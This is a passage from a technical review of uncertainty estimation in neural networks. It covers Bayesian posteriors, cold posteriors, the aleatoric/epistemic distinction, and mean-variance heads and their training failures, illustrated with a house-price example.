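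The theorem also gives the average mutual information for a model with $d$ weights fitted to $n$ examples. When the posterior is narrow, the mutual information at an input is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(F_x \Sigma)$, where $F_x$ is the Fisher information of one label at that input and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance. Over inputs like those in the training data, $F_x$ averages to $F$. Since $\Sigma = F^{-1}/n$, the average mutual information is about $d/2n$ nats. For a price formula with 20 weights fitted to 10,000 sales, the omitted uncertainty is about 0.001 nats per prediction. For a network with a million weights and the same amount of data, the approximation gives 50 nats. It has broken down there, because the mutual information for a yes-or-no label cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

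### Why large networks fail the conditions

Developers tend to enlarge their networks as they collect more data. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied this case with two-layer networks. They restricted the hidden-layer weights to a finite list of settings and put a Gaussian prior on the last layer, which made the posterior predictive an exact mixture of Gaussians. With 200,000 random settings and ten input features, up to 98% of the settings kept a noticeable share of the posterior for some network and training set sizes. In larger problems a single setting often dominated, especially when the last layer had about as many weights as there were training examples. Fisher and Marzouk caution that a denser list might have given different results.

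They then built 1,000 hidden-layer settings designed to explain the training data equally well. Their predictions on new inputs still differed, and the predictive variance grew as the data, the input dimension and the network increased in proportion. The construction relies on an approximate formula, which they checked numerically, and on a prior that gives all its probability to such settings. It shows that predictions can still differ despite a good fit and more data, but not how often this happens under an ordinary prior.

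Many weight settings also fit equally well because they compute the same function. In a ReLU network, two hidden units can replace one without changing the output. A unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 contributes $6x$ for positive $x$. Two units with weights (1, 1.5) and (1.73, 2.60) contribute $1.5x + 4.5x$, the same total. The sum of the squared weights is also the same, 13, so weight decay favors neither version. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* proves that the posterior over such splits stays equally wide however much data is added. The Fisher information is zero along the directions in weight space that change only the split.

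This width is harmless for predictions. In the same paper's simulations, with up to 16,384 observations from a known network of five hidden units, predictions converged to the truth while the variance of the weights stayed constant. Uncertainty about weights is therefore different from uncertainty about predictions. A point posterior discards both, but only the loss of the second affects its predictions. Whether a point posterior is good enough depends on how much the predictions of plausible weight settings differ, not on how widely the weights vary.

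The predictions differ most at inputs that the data did not constrain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the estate agency. Suppose that every recorded sale is a terraced house, and that terraced houses sell within a month half the time, purely by chance. Either all windmills sell within a month or none do, with equal probability. The epistemic uncertainty about whether a windmill will sell within a month is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Recording ten million more terraced house sales would not reduce it, but recording one windmill sale would reduce it to zero.

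If windmills make up a share $\eta$ of new sales, the chance that $n$ sales include none is $(1 - \eta)^n$, and the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.69 times that chance. If one house in 10,000 is a windmill, an average of 0.25 nats remains after 10,000 sales. A fixed-weight network trained on these sales would still give a definite probability for windmills, determined by its architecture and starting weights.

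### Sampling at low temperature

A Bayesian sampler can approach a point posterior gradually. Let $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$. Many samplers can instead draw from

$$p_T(w) \propto e^{-U(w)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. As $T$ falls, the density ratio $e^{(U(w_2) - U(w_1))/T}$ between a better setting $w_1$ and a worse setting $w_2$ grows without limit. At $T = 0$ all the probability sits on the MAP setting, or on several settings if they tie. In the one-weight model with four sales, the posterior variance is $0.2T$. The predictive variance at $x = 10$ falls from 21 at $T = 1$ to 3 at $T = 0.1$, and reaches the plug-in value of 1 at $T = 0$.

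In 2020 Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that sampling at $T = 1$ gave worse predictions than ordinary training, and that temperatures well below 1 gave much better ones. They called the distributions at $T < 1$ cold posteriors. A cold posterior counts the evidence more than once, which Bayes' rule does not allow, so the finding suggested that something in the standard setup was wrong.

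Later explanations mostly attribute the effect to the observation model and the data. Aitchison pointed out that image benchmarks often keep only pictures on which the annotators agreed. If three annotators all had to choose the same label, the probability that they did is $p^3$, and its logarithm is three times the usual term. Raising the likelihood to a higher power then corrects for the undercounted labels. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran very long and accurate samplers and found that cold temperatures were largely unnecessary without data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. These copies make it unclear how many independent observations a dataset contains. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2022 that the softmax observation model assumes noisier labels than these benchmarks have, and that cooling compensates.

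Under these explanations, a cold posterior can predict better even when the data leave the weights uncertain, so its better predictions do not show that the true posterior is close to a single point. A badly chosen prior over the weights is another possible cause, and Fisher and Marzouk note that the debate has not settled whether narrower distributions generalise better.

### A delta as an approximating family

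Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions $q$. It maximises a lower bound on $\log p(D)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. It is infinite whenever $q$ puts probability on an event that the prior gives probability zero. A continuous prior gives every single point probability zero, so the bound is minus infinity for every delta. The bound therefore cannot rank deltas, even though it is natural to read ordinary training as the case in which $q$ is a delta.

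A narrow Gaussian shows where the infinity comes from. For one weight with prior variance $s^2$ and a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\hat w$ and standard deviation $\tau$,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\tau^2 + \hat w^2}{2 s^2} - \frac{1}{2} + \log\frac{s}{\tau}.$$

The last term grows by 2.3 nats per weight each time $\tau$ shrinks by a factor of ten, but it does not depend on $\hat w$. If a developer fixes a tiny $\tau$ and drops the constant, the bound reduces to the log-likelihood minus $\hat w^2 / 2s^2$, which is the MAP objective. MAP training therefore finds the best point if the developer has already chosen to use a point, but the bound is always highest at some nonzero width. In the one-weight model with four sales, it is highest at $\tau^2 = 0.2$, the exact posterior variance. Gal's derivation of the delta, which maximizes only the fit to the training data, works because it leaves out the divergence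 term.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani raised this problem in 2018 with a popular Bayesian interpretation of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. Dropout either keeps each weight or sets it to zero, so the weight's distribution is a mixture of two deltas, which has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior. They proposed an alternative objective that compares slightly blurred distributions and subtracts the part that grows without limit. Dropout can still be useful in practice, but justifying it as variational inference requires this change to the objective.

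### Reducible uncertainty without random weights

So far epistemic uncertainty has meant disagreement among plausible weights, and a network with one setting has none by definition. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from a decision instead. Let $p_n$ be the prediction that some learning method produces from $n$ observations, and let $\ell(a, z)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $z$. Uncertainty is the loss that the decision maker expects from the best available action:

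$$h[p_n] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_n}[\ell(a, z)].$$

For a point estimate under squared error, $h$ is the variance. For a stated probability under the NLL, it is the entropy. Reducible uncertainty is the expected fall after unlimited further data:

$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big].$$

The definition needs a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. The learning method can be ordinary training, so the weights need not be random. In an earlier abstract, Bickford Smith and colleagues wrote that the usual link between random parameters and reducible uncertainty is spurious.

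For example, the newer of the agency's two advertising sites has sold one house in five within a month, so the plug-in probability is 20%, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. After thousands more adverts, the entropy will fall to 0.20 if the site's true rate is 5%, but rise to 0.61 if it is 30%. Further data can therefore leave a correct forecaster more uncertain than before.

The agency does not know the true rate, but it can simulate future results. It draws a sale or no sale, with a 20% chance of a sale, adds the result to the record, recomputes the rate and draws again. Across many simulations, the long-run rate follows a Beta(1, 4) distribution, which averages 20% but varies widely. The average final entropy is 0.42 nats, so the expected reduction is about 0.08 nats. For the old site, with 300 sales from 1,000 adverts, the same procedure gives about 0.0005 nats. Every prediction uses a single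 plug-in rate, but the procedure still distinguishes the site with a long record from the one with a short record. Statisticians call the distribution of long-run values a martingale posterior, and Bickford Smith and colleagues point out the connection.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) puts uncertainty on the data in a related way. The method assigns random importance to the observed examples and to invented ones drawn from a prior, then fits one network to each resulting weighted dataset. It needs the invented examples because reweighting past sales of terraced houses cannot produce uncertainty about windmill prices.

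Data simulated by a fixed-weight network reflect the network's own mistakes. If it wrongly gives windmills a 99% chance of selling, its simulated windmills will mostly sell, and the estimated reduction in uncertainty will be tiny. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the estimate depends on how well the model simulates new data, and that uncertainty alone cannot show whether to trust a model. Retraining a large network on each simulated future would also take a lot of computation.

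Mutual information has the same problem. In small models with exact Bayesian inference, they found that it could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy when there was little data. It more closely tracked the information the next observation would give about the parameters. They suggest that this explains why BALD is useful for choosing which points to label, since active learning usually looks only a few labels ahead.

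More data is also only one way to improve a model. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained classifiers on a simulated problem with known true probabilities, repeating each experiment 100 times. A flexible network was overconfident with few examples, and its uncertainty rose towards the true level as the data grew. Networks with only one or two units per hidden layer stayed too uncertain even with 20,000 examples. Wider networks removed this excess uncertainty, which an observer might have taken for noise. Alamri and colleagues therefore ask which resource, such as data, computation or a larger model, would reduce an uncertainty.

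### Should the two kinds be kept?

The answer for a fixed-weight network depends on the definition of "epistemic". A 2025 article in ICLR Blogposts, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, lists nine schools of thought on the two kinds of uncertainty. The first three definitions below come from that list, and the fourth is that of Bickford Smith and colleagues:

| Epistemic uncertainty means | For one network with fixed weights |
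|---|---|
| Disagreement between plausible models | Zero for every input |
| Number of plausible models | Smallest possible value |
| Distance from the training data | Can be large for unfamiliar inputs |
| Expected fall in uncertainty with more data | Can be positive, zero or negative |

Young proves that two of the most common ways of defining epistemic uncertainty conflict. One equates it with mutual information, and the other with the part of the uncertainty that vanishes as training data grow. In the windmill example, all 0.69 nats are epistemic by the first definition, but training on more terraced houses would never remove them. They cannot be aleatoric either, because training on a single windmill sale would remove them. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

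New data can even create mutual information. In another of Young's examples, two fair coins land independently, so their mutual information is zero. A sensor then reports only whether they match. Given that report, the first coin determines the second, and the mutual information rises to 0.69 nats.

One defence is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but replies that common practice relies on the narrower meaning, for example when developers test an uncertainty estimate by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows. Sale and co-authors defended the dichotomy more broadly in 2026. According to Alamri and colleagues, they argue that the split always depends on a stated setup, which specifies whether one may add data, input features or a richer class of models. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setup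 and epistemic in another, and they attribute the alleged failures to particular formulas.

This defence drops the claim that an uncertainty belongs permanently to one kind, which was much of what the critics attacked. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms have meaning once the setup is precise, but think researchers use them too loosely. The remaining disagreement is partly about vocabulary. A stronger, practical reason not to rely on the words alone is that the standard formulas often fail to separate the two quantities. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Mucsányi and co-authors tested twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for estimates of the two kinds.

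### Is mutual information the right measure?

Wimmer and co-authors argued in 2023 that mutual information violates reasonable requirements for a measure of ignorance. The agency might be unsure of the probability $p$ that windmills sell within a month. It might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, or it might have narrowed the options to 0 and 1, both equally likely. Wimmer and co-authors hold that the uniform belief represents complete ignorance and should have the highest epistemic uncertainty. But mutual information is 0.19 nats for the uniform belief and 0.69 nats, the maximum, for the two-point belief.

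They also require that epistemic uncertainty stay the same when a belief moves without changing its spread. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. Alamri and colleagues calculate that it is 0.030 nats for a uniform belief over 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.027 nats for one over 0.3 to 0.7. The variance of $p$ meets the requirement, since it is the same for both beliefs. But it still ranks the two-point belief as more uncertain than the uniform belief over 0 to 1, with variances of 0.25 and 0.083.

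Alamri and colleagues reply that these requirements are choices about the loss, which then determines the uncertainty measure. Scoring predictions with the NLL, which penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, leads to mutual information, and scoring them with squared error leads to variance.

The ranking also depends on what the agency wants to know. If it wants to predict the next sale, it has more to learn under the two-point belief, because a single windmill sale would replace a 50/50 forecast with certainty. Under the uniform belief, even perfect knowledge of $p$ would leave the forecast with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the agency wants to know $p$ itself, it has more to learn under the uniform belief, because finding $p$ among a thousand equally likely values takes 6.9 nats of information, while choosing between two takes 0.69. Mutual information with the label measures uncertainty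 about $p$ only as far as it affects the prediction, which is what matters to someone pricing or selling a house.

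## What does a variance head learn, and what does it miss?

A regressor with fixed weights can express uncertainty only through its observation model, and plain squared-error training gives every house the same error bar. A variance head is a second output, trained alongside the price prediction, that gives each house its own error bar. It tends towards the average squared error of the price prediction on similar training examples, which combines noise in the outcomes with systematic error in the prediction. Training does not determine the variance head's output for houses unlike any in the training data.

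### The mean-variance network

The design dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a variance output to a network that already predicted a mean. For a house with description $x$ and price $y$, let $f(x)$ be the predicted price and $\sigma^2(x)$ the predicted variance. Leaving out a constant, the Gaussian NLL of the sale is

$$L = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x).$$

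The first term alone would be smallest for an infinite variance, but the second term grows with the variance and prevents this. The prices are enough to train both outputs, so nobody has to label houses as easy or hard to price.

A variance must be positive, so Nix and Weigend passed the raw output $s$ through an exponential, which makes $s$ the logarithm of the variance:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-s(x)}(y - f(x))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s(x).$$

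Kendall and Gal recommend this form because it is more numerically stable and avoids division by zero. Some developers use softplus, $\log(1 + e^s)$, instead of the exponential.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}\right).$$

Training raises the predicted variance when the error is larger than the predicted standard deviation and lowers it when the error is smaller. Nix and Weigend point out that this amounts to training a separate network whose targets are the squared errors of the mean prediction.

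They gave the variance output its own hidden layer, connected to the input and to the hidden units behind the mean. In their experience, attaching it directly to the mean's hidden units gave worse results. According to *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023), the usual modern version does attach it directly, and deep ensembles commonly use such networks as members. Training can be unstable, but there are several remedies.

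A variance head can learn accurate error bars. Nix and Weigend trained a network on 1,000 simulated points whose noise varied with the input in a known way, and tested it on 100,000 more. Of the test errors, 67.0% lay within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

### The best variance for a fixed mean

Suppose the price prediction $f(x)$ is fixed, and let $S$ be the expected squared error at $x$. If the head outputs the variance $v$, the expected loss and its derivative are

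$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S}{v} + \log v\right), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{S}{v^2}\right).$$

The derivative is zero at $v = S$, so the best variance is the expected squared error. If $m(x)$ is the true average price of such houses and $\sigma_0^2$ the true noise variance, then

$$v^* = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \sigma_0^2 + (m(x) - f(x))^2.$$

The product term drops out because the noise averages to zero around $m(x)$.

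In one small neighbourhood, with prices in units of 10,000 euros, the noise variance is 1, but weight decay has smoothed over the neighbourhood's peculiarities, and the network undervalues every house there by 2. The head's best output is 1 + 2² = 5, which gives an expected loss of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the true noise variance. The head would also output 5 for a neighbourhood with unbiased predictions and a noise variance of 5, so its output does not distinguish the two cases.

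The wider error bar is useful to the agency. A 95% interval based on a variance of 5 contains 99% of the prices in the undervalued neighbourhood, but one based on the true noise contains only 48%. Calling the variance aleatoric is a mistake, though, because four of the five units would disappear if the agency used a more flexible network or weaker weight decay.

Nix and Weigend described the variance output from the start as the sum of system noise and model misspecification. In their test on a record of a laser's intensity, the only known noise was a rounding error of at most 0.5, but the predicted standard deviations reached 6.92, so the largest error bars came almost entirely from the network's own mistakes. The error bars were less reliable outside the training set, where 88.0% of errors on about 24,000 points fell within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 94.9% on the training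 points.

The gap arises because the head fits errors on the training data, which are smaller than errors on new data. Take a correct linear price formula with 20 weights, a noise variance of 1 and 100 sales. After a least-squares fit, the average squared error on those sales is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. On new sales of similar houses it is about 1 + 20/100 = 1.2, where the extra 0.2 comes from uncertainty about the weights. A head that matched the training errors would predict a variance of 0.8, missing that extra 0.2 and also understating the noise. The head therefore learns systematic errors that remain in the training data, such as the undervalued neighbourhood, but misses errors that don't appear there because the network has fitted the noise.

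### Molecules without noise

Energies computed with a quantum-chemical method contain no noise, because repeating the calculation for the same arrangement of atoms gives the same number. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ensembles of ten mean-variance networks to predict such energies. Any "aleatoric" variance the heads learned could therefore only reflect the networks' errors.

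Tolloso and colleagues trained some ensembles directly on 5,000 energies from an accurate but computationally demanding method. They trained others first on 50,000 energies from a less demanding method, then on the 5,000, a stage called fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the heads' variances remained conservative on the training examples but fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on unseen examples. They suggest that the heads learned to match the shrinking training errors and predicted similarly small variances for molecules on which the error had not shrunk.

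The calibration measure compares the average squared error with the average predicted variance within groups of predictions that have similar predicted variance. A score of 80 means that squared errors were about 81 times the predicted variance. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning, the heads scored about 80 on molecules absent from the training data and 200 on arrangements with higher energy than any in training. After 300 rounds of direct training, the scores were about 14 and 70.

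These values are from the end of training. The versions that Tolloso and colleagues selected on validation data had only one to three rounds of fine-tuning and were much better calibrated. Even so, the ensembles' total variance was about seven times worse calibrated on the high-energy arrangements than on familiar ones. The variance between ensemble members cannot explain this, because Tolloso and colleagues show algebraically that the total can understate the ensemble's squared error only where the heads understate their own members' errors.

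They also used the predicted uncertainty to choose which new energies to compute. Choosing the 500 arrangements with the largest head variance improved the model more than choosing 500 at random. The earlier simulated problems showed that active learning gains little from labels with high noise. But here the head variance was high where more data could correct the model's mistakes, so it was useful for choosing data even though its size was badly wrong.

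### Errors that count for less

The head also changes the price prediction. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted price is the error divided by the variance,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = -\frac{y - f(x)}{\sigma^2(x)},$$

so a given error matters less where the predicted variance is large. If the network typically misses terraced houses by 20,000 euros and farmhouses by 90,000, an error of the same size on a farmhouse has about a twentieth of the influence. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation. It also reduces the effect of wrongly recorded prices, provided that the network can learn from the inputs where such mistakes are common.

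Giving less weight to noisy data is statistically sound. Suppose the agency has two independent valuations of a house, one with error variance 1 and the other with 9. Their plain average has variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, while an average weighted by inverse variance has variance 0.9. Sluijterman and colleagues make the same argument for the mean-variance network, provided the predicted mean is already reasonable. Otherwise the network gives less weight to regions it has fitted badly, which is a common cause of training failure.

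In Nix and Weigend's simulation, weighting lowered the test error from 0.593 to 0.570 of the outcomes' total variance. Perfect knowledge of the mean would have given 0.563. *Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) added a second output to three recent forecasting networks and tested them on five electricity markets. The point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. Having a second output mattered much more than whether it shared the main network or had a full network of its own. But Cataldo also cites an earlier study by Stirn and co-authors in which predicting the variance made point predictions worse on four smaller networks.

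### Noise on the class scores

A classifier's probabilities already depend on the input, so a variance head needs a different place to act. Kendall and Gal put it on the class scores, or logits, before the softmax. The network outputs a score $f_k(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k(x)$ for each class $k$. To make a prediction, it adds random Gaussian noise of that size to each score, applies the softmax and averages over many draws:

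$$p(y = k \mid x, w) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon_t\big)_k, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The average probability has no known exact formula, but estimating it by sampling takes little compute because the main network runs only once. For a yes-or-no question with a score of 2, the probability without noise is 0.88. Averaging over noise in the score with a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to about 0.78.

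The weights are fixed and the noise is part of the observation model, so this is not averaging over plausible weights, though it looks similar. The result is one set of class probabilities, which a plain softmax could also output for any given input. The noise may help during training, because the network can raise it on images with unreliable labels and so reduce their influence.

An ordinary softmax classifier is equivalent to a model in which each class has a utility, equal to its score plus random noise, and the label is the class with the highest utility. The noise terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-like curve. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, consider these noise assumptions too restrictive. An annotator looking at a dog may confuse several breeds but is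 unlikely to choose "elephant", so the noise should differ between classes and be correlated among similar ones. Their classifier, HET, uses Gaussian noise with a covariance matrix that depends on the image. It learned, for example, that the noise for two similar Swiss breeds, the Appenzeller and the Entlebucher, was strongly related.

A full covariance matrix for 21,843 classes is impractically large. HET approximates it by a product of narrow matrices plus a diagonal. Even this took over 2.2 billion parameters for one network, which a cheaper variant cut to 44.8 million. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the longest training runs gave these results:

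| Noise on the class scores | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain softmax) | 76.7% | 1.08 |
| Independent between classes | 78.7% | 0.95 |
| Correlated (HET) | 79.3% | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement came from having input-dependent noise at all, and the correlations added less.

*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) moved the noise from the class scores to the last hidden layer. The existing weights carry it forward to the class scores, so the number of extra parameters no longer depends on the number of classes. On a network with 102.9 million parameters and about 21,000 classes, HET added 88% more parameters and improved top-choice precision by 1.4%, while the new version, HET-XL, added 8% and improved precision by 2.4%. HET-XL also worked on a dataset of up to 4 billion images and nearly 30,000 classes, where a modest-sized model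 with HET did not fit into memory.

A method with better accuracy and NLL is not necessarily better at identifying which of its predictions are wrong. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, including Kendall and Gal's classifier, HET and HET-XL. It measured how often a wrong prediction received a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Most methods scored within 0.014 of a plain softmax network, and HET-XL did no better than older methods such as deep ensembles. Noise heads are supposed to capture ambiguity in the labels, but almost all methods had similar rank correlations with disagreement among human annotators, between 0.37 and 0.46.

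### Kendall and Gal's experiments

In 2017 Kendall and Gal compared noise heads with uncertainty over the weights on two image tasks. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. In depth regression, it predicts how far away each pixel is. They approximated uncertainty over the weights with Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps randomly switching off units during prediction, and averaged the predictions from 50 runs. The version with only a noise head had fixed weights. For depth regression they replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which penalises the absolute error and usually worked better.

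Segmentation scores are intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area.

| | Plain network | Noise head | Dropout sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid (street scenes), higher is better | 67.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| NYUv2 (indoor scenes), higher is better | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Make3D (depth), relative error | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
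| Make3D (depth), root-mean-square error | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.08 |

The combined models set new records at the time, but the segmentation gains were small. Kendall and Gal's own version of the plain street-scene network beat the original by 0.2 points, about as much as the segmentation gains themselves. On depth, the noise head cut the relative error by 11% but left the root-mean-square error unchanged. This is consistent with the loss giving less weight to distant pixels, where the predicted noise was high and absolute errors are largest.

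The maps of predicted noise were sensible, with high values for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. Dropout sampling gave high uncertainty for objects that were rare in training, such as people in the indoor scenes. In one street scene, the network failed to mark a footpath, and its dropout uncertainty was high there but its predicted noise was not.

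The noise head and dropout ranked pixels by difficulty almost equally well. When Kendall and Gal discarded the most uncertain pixels, accuracy on the rest rose by nearly the same amount whichever measure they used. They concluded that a model with only one kind of uncertainty partly compensates for the missing kind, which is expected if the head's output includes model error. A noise head adds almost no computation, while 50 dropout runs can make prediction 50 times slower.

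### Outputs that are not Gaussian

Nix and Weigend noted that their method also works with single-peaked distributions other than the Gaussian, using one extra output for each extra parameter. With a Laplace distribution, the best scale for a fixed prediction is the expected absolute error instead of the expected squared error. This scale still includes model error, but a single extreme price affects it less.

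Quantile outputs do not assume any particular shape. To estimate the price $q$ that 90% of similar houses stay below, the developer charges 0.9 for each euro by which $q$ is too low and 0.1 for each euro by which it is too high. For a general quantile level $\tau$, these charges are $\tau$ and $1 - \tau$. If $F(q)$ is the share of prices below $q$, the derivative of the expected charge is

$$(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau,$$

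which is zero when exactly the share $\tau$ lies below $q$. Two such outputs, at 5% and 95%, give a 90% interval that can reach further up than down. They do not describe what happens between or beyond the two limits.

A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994, outputs the means, variances and mixing proportions of several Gaussians. Suppose that houses with similar listings sell for about 300,000 euros if unrenovated and 500,000 if renovated, that half are renovated, and that the listings don't mention renovation. With prices in thousands of euros and noise of standard deviation 20 around each price, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 102, so its density is highest at a price at which hardly any house sells. Its expected NLL is 6.0, compared with 5.1 for the correct mixture of two Gaussians.

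This mixture resembles the three-curve posterior predictive for the terraced house, but its curves represent outcomes that occurred in the training data. The curves of a posterior predictive can also represent different explanations that the data did not rule out. A mixture density network with fixed weights represents only one such explanation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Kendall and Gal trained depth models on all, half or a quarter of the outdoor Make3D images, and also tested them on indoor images from NYUv2. The table gives the average variance of each kind over all test pixels.

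| Training images | Test images | Root-mean-square error | Predicted noise variance | Variance from dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More data reduced the dropout variance but left the predicted noise nearly constant. Kendall and Gal took this as evidence that the head had captured irreducible noise. But the squared error on new images also fell by more than half, and if the head had been predicting the expected squared error on those images, its output would have fallen too. The constant value is equally consistent with a head that follows the training errors.

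On the indoor images, which were nothing like the training scenes, the dropout variance nearly doubled but the predicted noise fell slightly. In segmentation, both measures were higher on indoor scenes than on familiar street scenes, but the noise measure rose much less, from 0.111 to 0.264, while the dropout measure rose from 1.36 to 11.8. Kendall and Gal concluded that modelling noise matters most when data are plentiful or predictions must be fast, and that uncertainty over the model is necessary for small datasets and safety-critical uses, because noise alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

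The reason is that the loss is a sum over training examples, none of which is a windmill, so the head's output for a windmill does not affect the loss. That output depends on the weights that fit the other houses, the architecture and the random initialization. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated curve whose noise grows with the input. The predicted mean was almost perfect where there were data, but the predicted variance was too small there and did not rise outside that range, where the mean predictions were poor.

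The exponential makes the problem worse. Far from the data, the raw outputs of a ReLU network change at a constant rate along any straight line from the origin, as in the proof about overconfident classifiers. Suppose the log-variance is $0.5x$, so that the variance rises from 1 at $x = 0$ to 2.7 at $x = 2$, the edge of the data. At $x = 10$ the variance is $e^5$, or about 148. If the log-variance were $-0.5x$ instead, the variance at $x = 10$ would be about 0.007. A modest trend in the noise, which may be real within the data, therefore becomes a very large or very small predicted variance further out, regardless of how wrong the prediction is there.

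Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained networks with a mean and a variance output to predict the movements of simulated robots. In states the robot had not visited before, the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded. Kang and colleagues studied gentler shifts, to unfamiliar images, where the predictions of such networks tended to drift towards a wide bell curve.

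To limit this problem, Chua and colleagues kept the variance between the lowest and highest values that the network predicted on its training data. This worked significantly better than leaving the output free, but it also caps the variance for unfamiliar inputs. In the one-weight price model, the correct predictive variance at $x = 10$ is 21, but a head trained on sales at $x = \pm 1$, where the expected squared error is about 1, could predict at most about 1. A windmill's error bar could be no wider than that of the training house with the highest predicted variance.

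## Why do variance heads go wrong in training, and which fixes work?

Training a variance head with the Gaussian NLL can fail in three ways. The predicted variances can shrink almost to zero, training can stall where the predictions are worst, and the layers beneath the head can lack the information it needs. The remedies are to change the loss, block some of its gradients, add penalties or priors, or fit the variance separately after training. In recent tests, fitting the variance on held-out data after training worked best overall, although other methods did better on some tasks.

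### Variances that collapse

With $r$ for the predicted price minus the actual price and $v$ for the predicted variance, the Gaussian NLL of one sale and its gradients are:

$$L = \frac{r^2}{2v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \frac{r}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v - r^2}{2v^2}.$$

A flexible network can fit a training sale exactly, so that $r = 0$. The loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\log v$, which falls without limit as $v$ approaches zero, while its gradient $1/(2v)$ gets steeper. With prices in units of 10,000 euros, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and reducing it from 1 to one millionth lowers it by 6.9. If the head then predicts a variance of one millionth for a new house and the predicted price is off by 10,000 euros, the loss on that house is about 500,000.

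If the predicted price exactly matches even one sale, the loss is unbounded, because the predicted variance there can shrink towards zero. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that even a heavily penalised price curve is likely to pass exactly through some data point, so a penalty on the mean alone does not help. Some developers add a small constant to the variance. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use one millionth in *CAAL*, a method for choosing which air-pollution samples to measure. The constant gives the loss a lower bound, but a variance of one millionth can still be far too small.

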